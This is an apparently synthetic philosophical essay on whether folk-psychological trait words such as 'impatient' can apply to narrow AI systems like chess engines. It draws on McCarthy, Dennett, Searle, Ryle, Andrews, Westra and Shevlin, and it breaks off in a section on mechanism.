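# Whether Folk-Psychological Traits Can Be Attributed to Narrow AI Systems

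## Traits, mental states, and narrow and general AI systems

People often describe machines with words for human character. Chess players call one engine aggressive and another cautious, passengers call a self-driving car timid, and a losing player may complain that "the chess engine is impatient". Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about what these descriptions mean when the machine does only one job. Some hold that trait words apply wherever they help to predict behaviour. Others hold that only something with a broad enough mind, or the right kind of mind, can have traits. Still others think engineers' own terms would describe the machine better.

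The complaint that the chess engine is impatient raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether its meaning is clear, whether it is true, and whether it is useful. "Impatient" might mean that the engine moves long before its clock requires, that it takes a pawn now and gives up a better position twenty moves later, or that waiting annoys it. A speaker who has not chosen between these meanings has not yet claimed very much. Once the speaker chooses one, there is usually something to check, though it is much easier to check a clock than to check for annoyance. The description can be useful even if nothing in the engine resembles impatience, because a player who thinks of the engine as impatient may steer for slow, closed positions and win more often.

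Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, separates whether it is true that the language models behind chatbots have mental states from whether it is useful to say so. On the "mere roleplay" position he describes, it is false that a chatbot has mental states but reasonable to treat it as if it did, much as a reader follows a character in a novel without believing the character exists. He also distinguishes ironic attributions, which the speaker does not mean literally, from unironic ones, which the speaker would stand by if pressed. A lot of talk about chess engines is presumably ironic, so facts about how the engines work would not refute it.

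When attributing mental states to a system helps predict its behavior, that success needs explaining, but the explanation need not be that the attribution is true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that talk of beliefs and desires predicts people so well because beliefs and desires really exist in their heads, and Shevlin considers how the same argument might apply to a machine. But readers also predict the behavior of characters in novels fairly well, and the explanation there lies in the author's mind.

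In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) clarifies his claim that language models do not literally have beliefs. He means that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for what lies behind a model's output, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. He distrusts claims about what a system "really" is and prefers to ask how people use the word "belief" and how they should use it.

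### States, attitudes and traits

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, feelings and character. The philosopher Kristin Andrews calls it "our unschooled understanding of other people" in *Pluralistic Folk Psychology* on The Brains Blog, and her examples include driving in traffic, arranging childcare and choosing a present. Philosophers long used the term more narrowly, for explanation by "propositional attitudes", which are beliefs, desires and other states with content, such as the belief *that it is raining*. *Introduction to Folk Psychology* (Andrews, Spaulding and Westra, 2020) describes a broader research programme that also covers character, situations and social roles. One can predict that a driver will stop at a red light, for instance, without considering what the driver believes.

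Suppose Ana is playing chess against a slow opponent. Her annoyance is a passing state. Her belief that he is stalling and her desire for the game to end are attitudes. Her impatience is a trait, a lasting tendency to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in a characteristic way across many situations. Traits are dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass breaks if struck. Glass is fragile even when nothing strikes it, and Ana is impatient even while she sleeps. Andrews (2007) notes in *It's in your nature* that this makes it puzzling how a trait could cause anything. A wave of anger is an event and can cause another event, but a standing disposition is not an event, so if it causes behaviour at all, it must do so in some other way.

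The borders between these categories are not sharp. Ghijsen (2019), in *Traits, beliefs and dispositions in a pluralistic folk psychology*, considers the view that a belief is a bundle of dispositions to act, feel and reason in certain ways. If that is right, he argues, beliefs and traits differ only in degree, since traits tend to last longer and appear in more contexts. Knowing that a woman is helpful lets us predict her behavior at the office, at home and among friends, while knowing that she thinks spaghetti with clams is delicious helps mainly when it is on the menu. Some cases could be classed as either, and Ghijsen sees little difference between a trickster and a person who believes that it is fun to play tricks on people.

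A chess program does well on the first of Ghijsen's two measures, since it stays the same from game to game unless someone updates it. The second measure, range of contexts, is harder for it to meet. Andrews reports a suggestion by the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett that our judgements of a colleague's character work largely because we meet her only at work, but are likely to fail when we guess what she would be like on a road trip. Similarly, we only see a chess program play chess.

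### The dispute over what trait words do

People often describe one another using trait terms. In a 1986 study that Andrews cites, 65% of the terms students used to describe their classmates in confidence were trait terms. Andrews argues that at least some trait terms are not merely shorthand for beliefs and desires. An example of such shorthand would be using "Sue is generous" to mean that Sue wants to help others and believes that she can.

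Andrews gives everyday examples of explaining behaviour by traits. A colleague correctly predicts that Mary will not hold the lift, because Mary is self-centred. Mary does not believe that she is self-centred. If asked why she let the doors close, she might say that she noticed nobody, and this might be honest, since people call her self-centred because she fails to notice them. Another woman wants a long engagement because she is careful and takes things slowly, not because she doubts the match or wants more time to assess it. Andrews concludes that in such cases we explain what people do by who they are and not by what they think. She does not say this of every trait, since calling someone testy does imply something about that person's emotions.

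Andrews also draws on research with children. At three and a half, children can talk about other people's beliefs and desires, but in the studies she cites they did not predict behaviour from traits until elementary school, so the two abilities cannot be identical. Conversely, a therapy called Social Stories teaches autistic children to connect a label such as "happy" with smiling, hugging and laughing, and to make predictions from the label, without giving them an understanding of belief.

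In *Folk personality psychology*, Westra (2020) thinks that people ordinarily understand traits as *mentalistic* dispositions, or dispositions to form certain kinds of mental state. To call a woman compassionate is to expect her to want to help people in need, believe that helping is a duty, and feel sad when she encounters suffering. Expectations about her behaviour follow from these expectations about her mental states. People posit mental states to make sense of regularities in behaviour, and on Westra's account they posit traits to make sense of regularities in mental states.

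Westra has a fair amount of evidence that judging traits involves thinking about mental states. People are less inclined to call a man helpful if they learn that he helped unwillingly, even though his action was the same. Brain imaging shows that judging someone's traits draws heavily on the network that supports thinking about mental states. Four-year-olds who hear that a character is "nice", "mean" or "shy" can predict what the character will want and feel. Westra objects that the older experiments, which seemed to show that children start attributing traits late, asked children to predict behaviour from a small sample and never asked about traits directly, so a child who was only being cautious would have seemed not to understand traits. He is also unconvinced by the evidence from the therapy, because "happy" arguably names an emotion, several meta-analyses cast doubt on whether the method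 works, and many autistic people do reason about mental states.

Westra has the stronger case on the developmental evidence. But his conclusion is about how people *usually* understand traits, and he allows that someone might in principle attribute a trait without thinking of a mind. Mary's case also still partly supports Andrews. Westra could call Mary's self-centredness a disposition not to attend to other people, and attention is mental, but failing to notice someone is neither a belief nor a desire, which was Andrews's point. Ghijsen adds the example of a shopper who cuts into a supermarket queue. Bystanders call him rude at once, though they may have no idea what he believes about queues. Ghijsen also cites experiments by Bertram Malle and Jess Holbrook in which people inferred traits more slowly and less often than beliefs and desires, although the gap closed when the researchers chose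 behaviour that made a trait obvious.

Neither Andrews nor Westra is writing about machines in these papers, but their dispute bears on what a speaker is committed to in calling a chess engine "impatient". If "impatient" works as "self-centred" does for Mary, the sentence could be true of an engine with no beliefs or desires. If it works as "compassionate" does for Westra, listeners will take it to suggest annoyance or a wish to be done, and the sentence is false of an engine that has neither, unless the speaker makes clear that it describes only behaviour. Andrews's account does not automatically extend traits to machines, either. A small child who hears "I'm going to chase you!" can predict a chase without attributing any belief to her father, but she must still take him for an intentional agent, unlike a tape recorder that emits the same sounds. It is not obvious whether a chess engine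 counts as an intentional agent.

### Breadth and agency

A narrow system is an AI system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general-purpose agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps in many kinds of task. The two terms are not simple opposites, because "narrow" concerns only breadth, while "general-purpose agent" implies both breadth and agency (the capacity to pursue goals by acting). A system can have either without the other.

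A spam filter is narrow and does little that could be called pursuing a goal, since it only takes in a message and outputs a label. A chess engine is just as narrow, but it pursues a goal over a series of moves. Each move changes the position it will face next, and it selects moves for their effect on the rest of the game. A bare language model is very broad, as it can continue a contract, a sonnet or a computer program. But as Shanahan explains, it is only a function that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. One such system is a language-model agent, in which software runs the model in a loop, connects it to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back in, so that the agent can work through a long task in almost any field.

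Shanahan's willingness to attribute beliefs to a system depends more on its agency than on the breadth of its abilities. He finds it misleading to talk about the beliefs of something completely passive, and he thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, tools and finally a body. A trait is partly a tendency to act, so attributing traits probably requires at least as much agency as attributing beliefs.

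Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, have worked out a set of scales for comparisons like these, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so that control over a simulated board counts for less than control over a vehicle. Goal complexity rises as a system has to break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality measures the range of tasks. They scored four systems:

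| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (conversation only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The car is narrower than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores higher on every other scale. AlphaGo, the narrowest of the four, matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy. These scores are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the language models in the table are now several generations old, but small changes to the scores would not remove the separation between breadth and the other scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework, treats autonomy as a design choice: a weak system can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task, while designers may make a strong one stop regularly for its user's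 feedback.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a constituent of agency, which makes a narrow system less of an agent by definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) leaves breadth of task out of its five dimensions, which are interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The field has no standard definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which arguably includes the spam filter. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an autonomous agent to act over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and it is debatable whether even the chess engine does that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that agency in their sense does not require mental states like a human being's. An engineer can therefore call a chess engine an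 agent without showing that it is an intentional agent of the sort Andrews has in mind.

### Reinforcement learning, reward and policy

Many game-playing systems get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The system observes the state of its environment, such as the position on a chessboard, and takes an action. The environment then moves into a new state and returns a reward, which in the standard account is a single number, and the loop repeats. For chess, designers might set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

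*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the system learns from labeled examples. A spam filter, for instance, can learn from messages that users have marked as junk. In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the chess program which move was right. It gets a −1 at the end of a lost game, and the training procedure has to determine which of the forty moves before it to make less likely. "Reward" is a technical term here and does not imply that the system enjoys anything.

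Training produces a policy, the rule that determines what the system does in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes a policy as π(**u** | **x**), where **x** is the state and **u** is the action. In a chess program, **x** is a position and **u** is a move. Many training methods also estimate a value function, which gives the long-run reward that a state leads to. A state can bring little reward now and still have a high value, as when a player gives up a knight for a winning attack. Designers choose a number called the discount factor, which sets how much distant rewards count.

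Reward and policy are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for trait words. Designers choose the reward. Two chess programs trained with the same reward for winning can still learn different policies: one may attack from the opening, while the other builds pressure slowly and wins in the endgame. Because their reward is the same, any trait word that distinguishes them must describe a difference in their policies. A policy also covers positions the program has never encountered, so it determines what the program would do as well as what it has done. In that sense every trained program has many dispositions, and the debate is over which patterns among them, if any, deserve a name like "impatient".

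## The view that trait words apply wherever they help predict behaviour

On the most permissive view, a trait word applies to a pattern in a machine's behaviour whenever the word helps people predict what the machine will do, even if nobody has shown that the machine feels anything. The two classic defences of this way of talking, one by a computer scientist and one by a philosopher, are mostly about beliefs and desires, so it is unclear whether they also apply to a word like "impatient".

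### McCarthy's two tests

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) proposed two tests for applying mental words to a machine. An ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. His best-known example, a household thermostat, only just passes the second test.

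The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy ascribes three beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. He chose the example partly as a provocation and partly because such a simple case shows clearly what the ascription involves. The ascription still has a small benefit, because the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms.

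Trait words become more useful when something breaks. When McCarthy's house became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the actual cause was that a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Each of these hypotheses concerns a different part of the system, and a householder can understand all of them without a wiring diagram.

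Someone who has the complete program might seem to need no such words, since a simulation would show what the machine will do. McCarthy gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs anyway:

- We usually cannot observe the program's current state, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we do know about it.
- A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or may require facts about the surroundings that nobody has.
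- Beliefs can support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.
- Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in what they believe.

He points out that all six reasons to talk about a machine's beliefs come from limits on what people can know and work out. They are good reasons, but they would apply just as well if the beliefs were a convenient fiction.

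McCarthy ascribes each mental quality separately instead of first asking whether the machine has a mind. He declines to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities", because present machines have "rather varied little minds". A chess program can know where the pieces are and nothing else. He is stricter about what each particular quality requires. In his popular article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he says that a machine *likes* someone only if it wants that person's welfare, which requires it to have a concept of welfare.

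He also gives criteria for belief instead of a one-sentence definition. The criteria apply to a whole function, *B*(*s*, *p*), which is true when a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, include obvious consequences of one another, and change sensibly as new observations come in. As far as possible, the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two functions explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

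McCarthy suggests in a note that the problems people face have largely determined the structure of human intellect, so a Martian or a machine that solved the same problems would need something similar. But he thinks human motives have many accidental features that a Martian might lack and that we would not be inclined to program into machines. He gives no argument for this, but it is plausible for chess, since a good player has to keep track of the position but does not need to find waiting annoying. In the 1983 article he says that he does not support ascribing personalities to cars, boats and other machinery, and he asks who would want a computer that loses its temper. People who call chess engines impatient can use McCarthy's tests, but they go further than he did.

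### Three stances and a chess computer

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as its designers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips, though the assumption fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium.

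The *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and then predicts that it will do what would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett's example is the prediction that a chess computer will not take your knight, because it knows that it would then lose its rook and does not want to. A human player can predict this without seeing the program or the circuits.

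McCarthy's tests leave open whether useful ascriptions are true. Dennett largely answers that question by arguing that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, because being a believer involves nothing more than being predictable in this way.

But the intentional stance does not supply traits by itself. It assumes that the agent is rational and has the desires it ought to have, so it predicts what any competent player would do, while traits are supposed to distinguish one competent player from another. Dennett says in a footnote to *Real Patterns* (1991) that in chess the stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves. If there are thirty legal moves, three remain, and a trait word might help predict which one the player will choose.

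In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett describes a chess programmer who complained about a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict its play, because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, yet nothing in the program stated any such rule. McCarthy might have objected to "thinks", because he held that the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. The program has the habit whether or not it has a matching belief, so a trait word may be safer here than a belief word. Similarly, Mary, who let the lift doors close, can be self-centred without believing that she is.

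### Real patterns

Trait words might help predict behaviour and still be a pretence. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett imagines physicists who could predict the closing Dow Jones average by tracking every particle on Wall Street, without treating any broker as having beliefs. If such beings would not need to attribute beliefs to us, perhaps we are believers only from one another's point of view.

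Dennett's answer in *Real Patterns* starts with pictures made of 900 dots. Each shows five black bars, spoiled to different degrees by random errors. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to describe the bars and list the exceptions, as in "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". This is much shorter when there are few errors, but when errors swamp the bars, the list of exceptions is so long that it saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, *whether or not anyone can think of it*. Observers with different senses or interests may notice different patterns in the same data.

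He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, in which each cell is either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. In principle, the cells could be arranged into a general-purpose computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who realised this could predict what the grid would do next by working out White's best move, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The chess is still real even though the grid can be described completely in terms of its cells. The same reply can be made to the objection that a chess engine cannot be aggressive because it is "just code".

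Dennett tests whether a pattern is real by asking whether someone could get rich by betting on it. Astrology is popular and elaborate, but people have made money only by selling its patterns, not by betting on them. Agreement among players that an engine is impatient is not enough to pass this test, because they may all have heard other players say so. To show that the pattern is real, someone who uses the word to bet on the engine's moves must do better than someone who knows only that the engine plays well, and the two can be compared statistically.

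Dennett also allows that two interpreters could both predict well while disagreeing about some cases, and that no deeper fact need settle which of them is right. One player might call the engine impatient and another might call it greedy, and both could win their bets. Many such disputes could be settled by testing the engine in the right positions, such as one where it can win a pawn only by waiting. Dennett accepts that such tests often settle the matter, but he does not think they must. People who regard a trait as a definite fact about a system will find it hard to accept that some of these disputes may have no right answer.

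The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Biologists write that fruit flies decide and that neurons prefer one stimulus to another. Figdor's *literalism* is the view that biologists mean these verbs literally, and that the verbs refer to the same kinds of activity in flies and neurons as in people. She relies partly on mathematical models such as the drift-diffusion model, in which a chooser accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Psychologists developed this model to explain the speed and errors of human choices, and researchers later fitted it to fruit flies choosing between odours. Figdor thinks the researchers discovered that flies decide, much as scientists have discovered new members of other categories, and did not stretch the word "decide".

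Figdor writes about verbs, but a literalist about traits could extend the argument. Psychologists call a high threshold in this model "caution", because a chooser that waits for more evidence is slower and makes fewer mistakes. On this view, a program with a high threshold would be literally cautious. But very different things can obey the same equation. One equation describes both a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in certain electrical circuits, though only the weight is literally bouncing. A shared model does show that a fly and a person have some structure in common, but the literalist still has to argue that this structure is all that "decide" or "cautious" means.

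### Searle and the thermostat

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argues that McCarthy's thermostat refutes the whole approach. The study of the mind, he says, starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He asks what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If most machines had beliefs, he argues, minds would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could not explain what distinguishes minds from livers. Searle agrees that people find it natural to say a door "knows" when to open, because tools extend their own purposes, but he considers this a metaphor that proves nothing.

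McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answers that he never meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He thinks ascribing beliefs is useful only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, a child will understand if we say that a candle under the thermostat will fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which make arithmetic better even though nobody would have invented numbers just to count single objects.

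This answers the charge that the mind would be everywhere. Searle says openly that he asserts his starting point without argument, and McCarthy is free to reject it. But the comparison with numbers overstates how much the thermostat's belief is like a person's. The number 1 follows the same rules of arithmetic as 1,000, whereas the thermostat's belief does very little of what a person's does. If Ana thinks the room is too hot, she may open a window, take off her jumper, complain to the landlord or decide to put up with it, while the thermostat just turns off the furnace. By McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy, "it thinks the room is too hot" conveys only a small part of the information that the same words convey about Ana.

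Searle's list of kinds of belief includes "nervous" and "dogmatic", which describe how someone believes something. Many trait words similarly describe how someone acts. A thermostat has only one way to respond to a cold room, so there is no manner to describe. A chess engine can choose among dozens of moves and win in many ways, and two equally strong engines may play differently. This part of Searle's attack therefore does not count against calling a chess engine impatient.

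Searle would reject the engine anyway, because he holds that running a program is never enough for understanding or any other mental state. He imagines sitting in a closed room and following English rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. McCarthy replies that the process Searle carries out may understand Chinese even if Searle does not. If Searle is right, no number of successful predictions can show that a program understands anything. But his argument would show that a program lacks a trait only if the trait involves mental states, and Andrews and Westra disagree about whether traits do.

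### The lectern that wants to stay put

If a thing has beliefs and desires whenever attributing them yields good predictions, then lecterns have them and the theory is trivial. A lectern stands in the same place all day, so we could say that it wants to be there and believes that it already is, and our predictions would hardly ever fail.

Dennett raised the lectern example himself and answered that attributing beliefs and desires to it gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its desires to fit. McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs also excludes the lectern, since zero beliefs explain its behaviour as well as two do. In an earlier draft of the 1983 article, he compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero.

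This answer deals well with the lectern, but it still admits some odd cases. Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring, and to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, which he calls the unity condition. Mental terms are legitimate only when they unify episodes that nothing simpler would unify. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That description covers everything it does, so there is no reason to add that it wants food. Another animal may respond to many different sights and smells with many different movements, and these episodes may have nothing in common except that each was likely to bring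 it food. Saying that this animal wants food captures what the episodes share, which a list of triggers and responses would miss.

The thermostat fails Bennett's test, and excluding it helps the liberal view, because it was the example that made the view look silly. The view can still cover a chess computer without it. Millhouse (2021) tightens Dennett's account in another way, by asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. An interpretation that needs a long list of special exceptions would do badly on this test.

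However, the triviality objection arises again for trait words. Calling a stain *stubborn* is useful because it distinguishes that stain from others, predicts that an ordinary wash will not remove it, and suggests a stronger detergent. But the word is not legitimate in McCarthy's sense, because a stubborn person resists reasons and requests, and nobody can reason with a stain. If helping to predict behaviour were enough for a trait word to apply, stains would have character traits, so the liberal view needs both of McCarthy's tests, legitimacy and usefulness.

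### What "impatient" would have to tell us

To apply the test of legitimacy to a chess program, we need to know what "impatient" implies about a person. Calling Ana impatient implies at least that she tends to accept less to have it sooner, that she does this in many situations, and that she does it more than most people. A program could match all of this. It would have to give up larger gains later for smaller gains now, in many kinds of position, and more often than other programs of similar strength.

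To count as impatient, a program would also have to choose the smaller gain *because* the larger one comes later. A program that searches only six moves ahead may take a pawn because its search doesn't reach a larger gain on the tenth move. We do not call people impatient for passing up something they didn't know about, so "short-sighted" describes this program better.

If "impatient" also implies annoyance, as it would on Westra's account, McCarthy's rule of taking mental qualities one at a time suggests ascribing only the preference for earlier gains. Using "impatient" to describe that preference is then risky, because listeners may infer annoyance too.

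McCarthy says that to be useful, an ascription has to distinguish a machine's present state from its other possible states, or from the states of other machines. A lasting trait cannot distinguish the program today from the same program yesterday, so most of its usefulness must come from comparisons with other programs. Suppose opponents offer a chess engine a pawn as bait in a hundred games, and it takes the pawn seventy times. If comparable engines take it twenty times, calling this one "impatient" starts to be informative. If they also take it seventy times, the word does not help anyone choose a strategy against this engine in particular.

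"Impatient" would be more useful if it covered several habits. For example, the engine might also launch attacks before its pieces are ready and rush to exchange queens for a small advantage. These moves look different on the board, but "impatient" might let someone who had seen two of the habits predict the third, which is the kind of unity Bennett asks for. If the only evidence is that the engine always replies within two seconds, "it replies within two seconds" is the better description. An opponent who was told the engine is impatient might waste a pawn on bait that it has no tendency to take.

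## The view that traits require a mind of some breadth or kind

Many people would refuse to call a chess program impatient even if it gave up large later gains for small early ones, in many kinds of position and more often than its rivals. They might have any of three reasons. Some think a trait has to show itself in many areas of life, and the program only plays chess. Others think the program's moves come from the wrong kind of process. Still others think that impatience involves irritation and that the program feels nothing. These reasons would rule out different things. A general-purpose agent could act in many areas and feel nothing, while a fish might feel irritation but have only a few ways of acting on it.

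### Breadth

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguishes *single-track* dispositions, which show up in nearly the same way every time, from *many-track* dispositions, which show up in many different ways. A habitual smoker, for example, has a single-track disposition to light his pipe whenever he is not eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral. Character traits are usually many-track. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe her heroine's actions, words, thoughts and feelings in many situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because no single reaction would have captured it.

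Ryle's contrast suggests an argument against traits in narrow systems, though he was not writing about AI. Trait words name many-track dispositions, but a system with one task has only one setting in which to show a disposition. Any disposition the chess program has would then be more like the smoker's habit than like pride.

But chess may not be only one setting in the relevant sense. If the program's impatience covers pawn captures, queen exchanges and early attacks, it already has several tracks. The argument works only if the tracks must run through different *activities*, such as driving, shopping and talking to one's children, and Ryle never says they must. He even counts hardness as many-track, since a hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Dennett's *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* adds the example of a bank balance,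 which amounts to a large set of the bank's dispositions to honour payments, charge interest and dispense cash. Neither hardness nor a bank balance is a character trait, so a disposition can have many tracks without being a trait, though a trait may still need many tracks.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives a better reason to think a range of activities matters. Shevlin thinks language models may have something like beliefs, and considers the objection that chess computers would then have them too. He answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess and lead only to conclusions about chess. A scientific category covering both these states and human beliefs would probably be too general to explain much about people. A language model's belief-like states cover almost every subject people write about, and the model can combine them.

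How general a category should be depends on what it is meant to explain. Shevlin compares the eyes of vertebrates with those of insects and molluscs, which can use a different type of light-sensitive cell. The type of cell is essential to an account of vertebrate vision, but an account of animal vision in general has to be more abstract. Similarly, the description "tends to accept less to have it sooner" is too general to explain much about Ana's character, but it might be suitable for comparing her with a chess program.

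Shevlin's argument is also weaker for traits than for beliefs. Ana's belief that it is raining affects what she does by combining with other beliefs, such as her belief about where she left her umbrella. A belief that could combine only with beliefs about chess would lack much of what makes something a belief. Impatience does not depend on such connections. If it appears only in chess, it has a smaller range, but it is not obviously something other than impatience.

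Some human dispositions also have a small range. Ryle describes a man who is interested in symbolic logic, reads about it, works on problems in it and neglects lectures on other subjects. He treats this interest as a motive that explains the man's behaviour, just as vanity explains a vain man's. Similarly, someone might wait calmly in queues and traffic but be unable to bear a slow game of chess. Nobody would call him an impatient man, but his friends could truthfully call him an impatient chess player, and knowing this would help them decide whether to play him.

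A defender of the breadth requirement can answer that Tom could have been impatient elsewhere, and that his impatience at the board is notable because he is patient in queues, whereas the program has no behaviour outside chess to compare. This difference is a reason to add "at chess" to the description of the program, but not to withdraw the description.

Animals with small repertoires make it hard to say how much breadth is enough. People readily call a fish aggressive if it attacks every rival that approaches its nest, though it does little besides feed, flee, court and fight. If four activities are enough and one is too few, it is unclear whether a program that plays chess, Go and shogi has enough breadth. Breadth seems to be a better guide to how informative a trait word is than to whether the word applies.

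Ryle is stricter about words such as "careful" and "prudent", which he thinks require applying standards and not only meeting them. He points out that we do not call a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, even though it performs its tricks flawlessly. A careful person is ready to notice mistakes, correct them and learn from other people's. A chess program notices and corrects mistakes a little when it rejects a promising move after its search finds the opponent's best reply. But if its policy is fixed, it will probably repeat a losing blunder when the same position recurs. This counts against calling the program careful, but not against calling it impatient, since people can be impatient without any skill or thought.

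### Mechanism

Even a program with enough breadth might produce its behaviour in the wrong way. Shevlin calls a mental concept *deep* if it depends partly on the inner mechanism that produces the behaviour, and *shallow* if it depends mostly on behaviour and function.

His main example is aphantasia, a condition in which people report little or no mental imagery. They are slower but more accurate than other people at tasks that most people perform with imagery, such as judging how an object would look when rotated. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. This suggests that "mental imagery" is a fairly deep concept, because it requires certain mechanisms, such as using the brain's visual circuits when there is nothing to see.

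Nausea is also deep, since it is tied to a specific bodily function. Shevlin suggests that pain and emotion may be deep as well. Boredom is shallower, because it can be roughly described as getting less stimulation than one prefers, though Shevlin does not claim that any AI system is bored. Belief and desire are shallow too. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say he believes eating meat is wrong without asking how his brain stores the belief.

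One might object that this is only about what words mean. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this difference in usage has no bearing on the physics of fluids. Shevlin largely agrees, but he thinks the meanings of everyday mental words still matter when people decide whether to apply them to AI systems.

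Shevlin does not discuss impatience or dominance, but his distinction between shallow and deep suggests how to classify them. Impatience seems to have a part of each kind. The preference for earlier gains is shallow because it can be described without saying what produces it, while irritation is deep because it is an emotion. Dominance looks shallower, since calling one animal dominant over another may mean only that the other gives way. Calling someone *domineering* adds a desire to control others, but desire is also shallow on Shevlin's account.

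A preference for earlier gains is a pattern in choices, so a chess program whose choices show that pattern has the preference, however it makes them. Mental imagery is different because it is one means of rotating objects in the mind, and some people with aphantasia do the task by another means. The comparison with aphantasia works better for irritation, which is one possible cause of the pattern, because a program could show the pattern without being irritated.

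Realists like Fodor think that even belief depends on a system's internal structure. Fodor's theory, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, holds that thinking is computation over mental representations. These representations must have parts that recombine, so that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. They must also allow an unlimited number of different thoughts. A system could therefore behave exactly as if it had beliefs without having any. A chess program might partly meet these requirements, since a program that can represent a white knight attacking a black queen can usually also represent the queen attacking the knight. But there are only finitely many chess positions, so the program does not need an unlimited number of thoughts.

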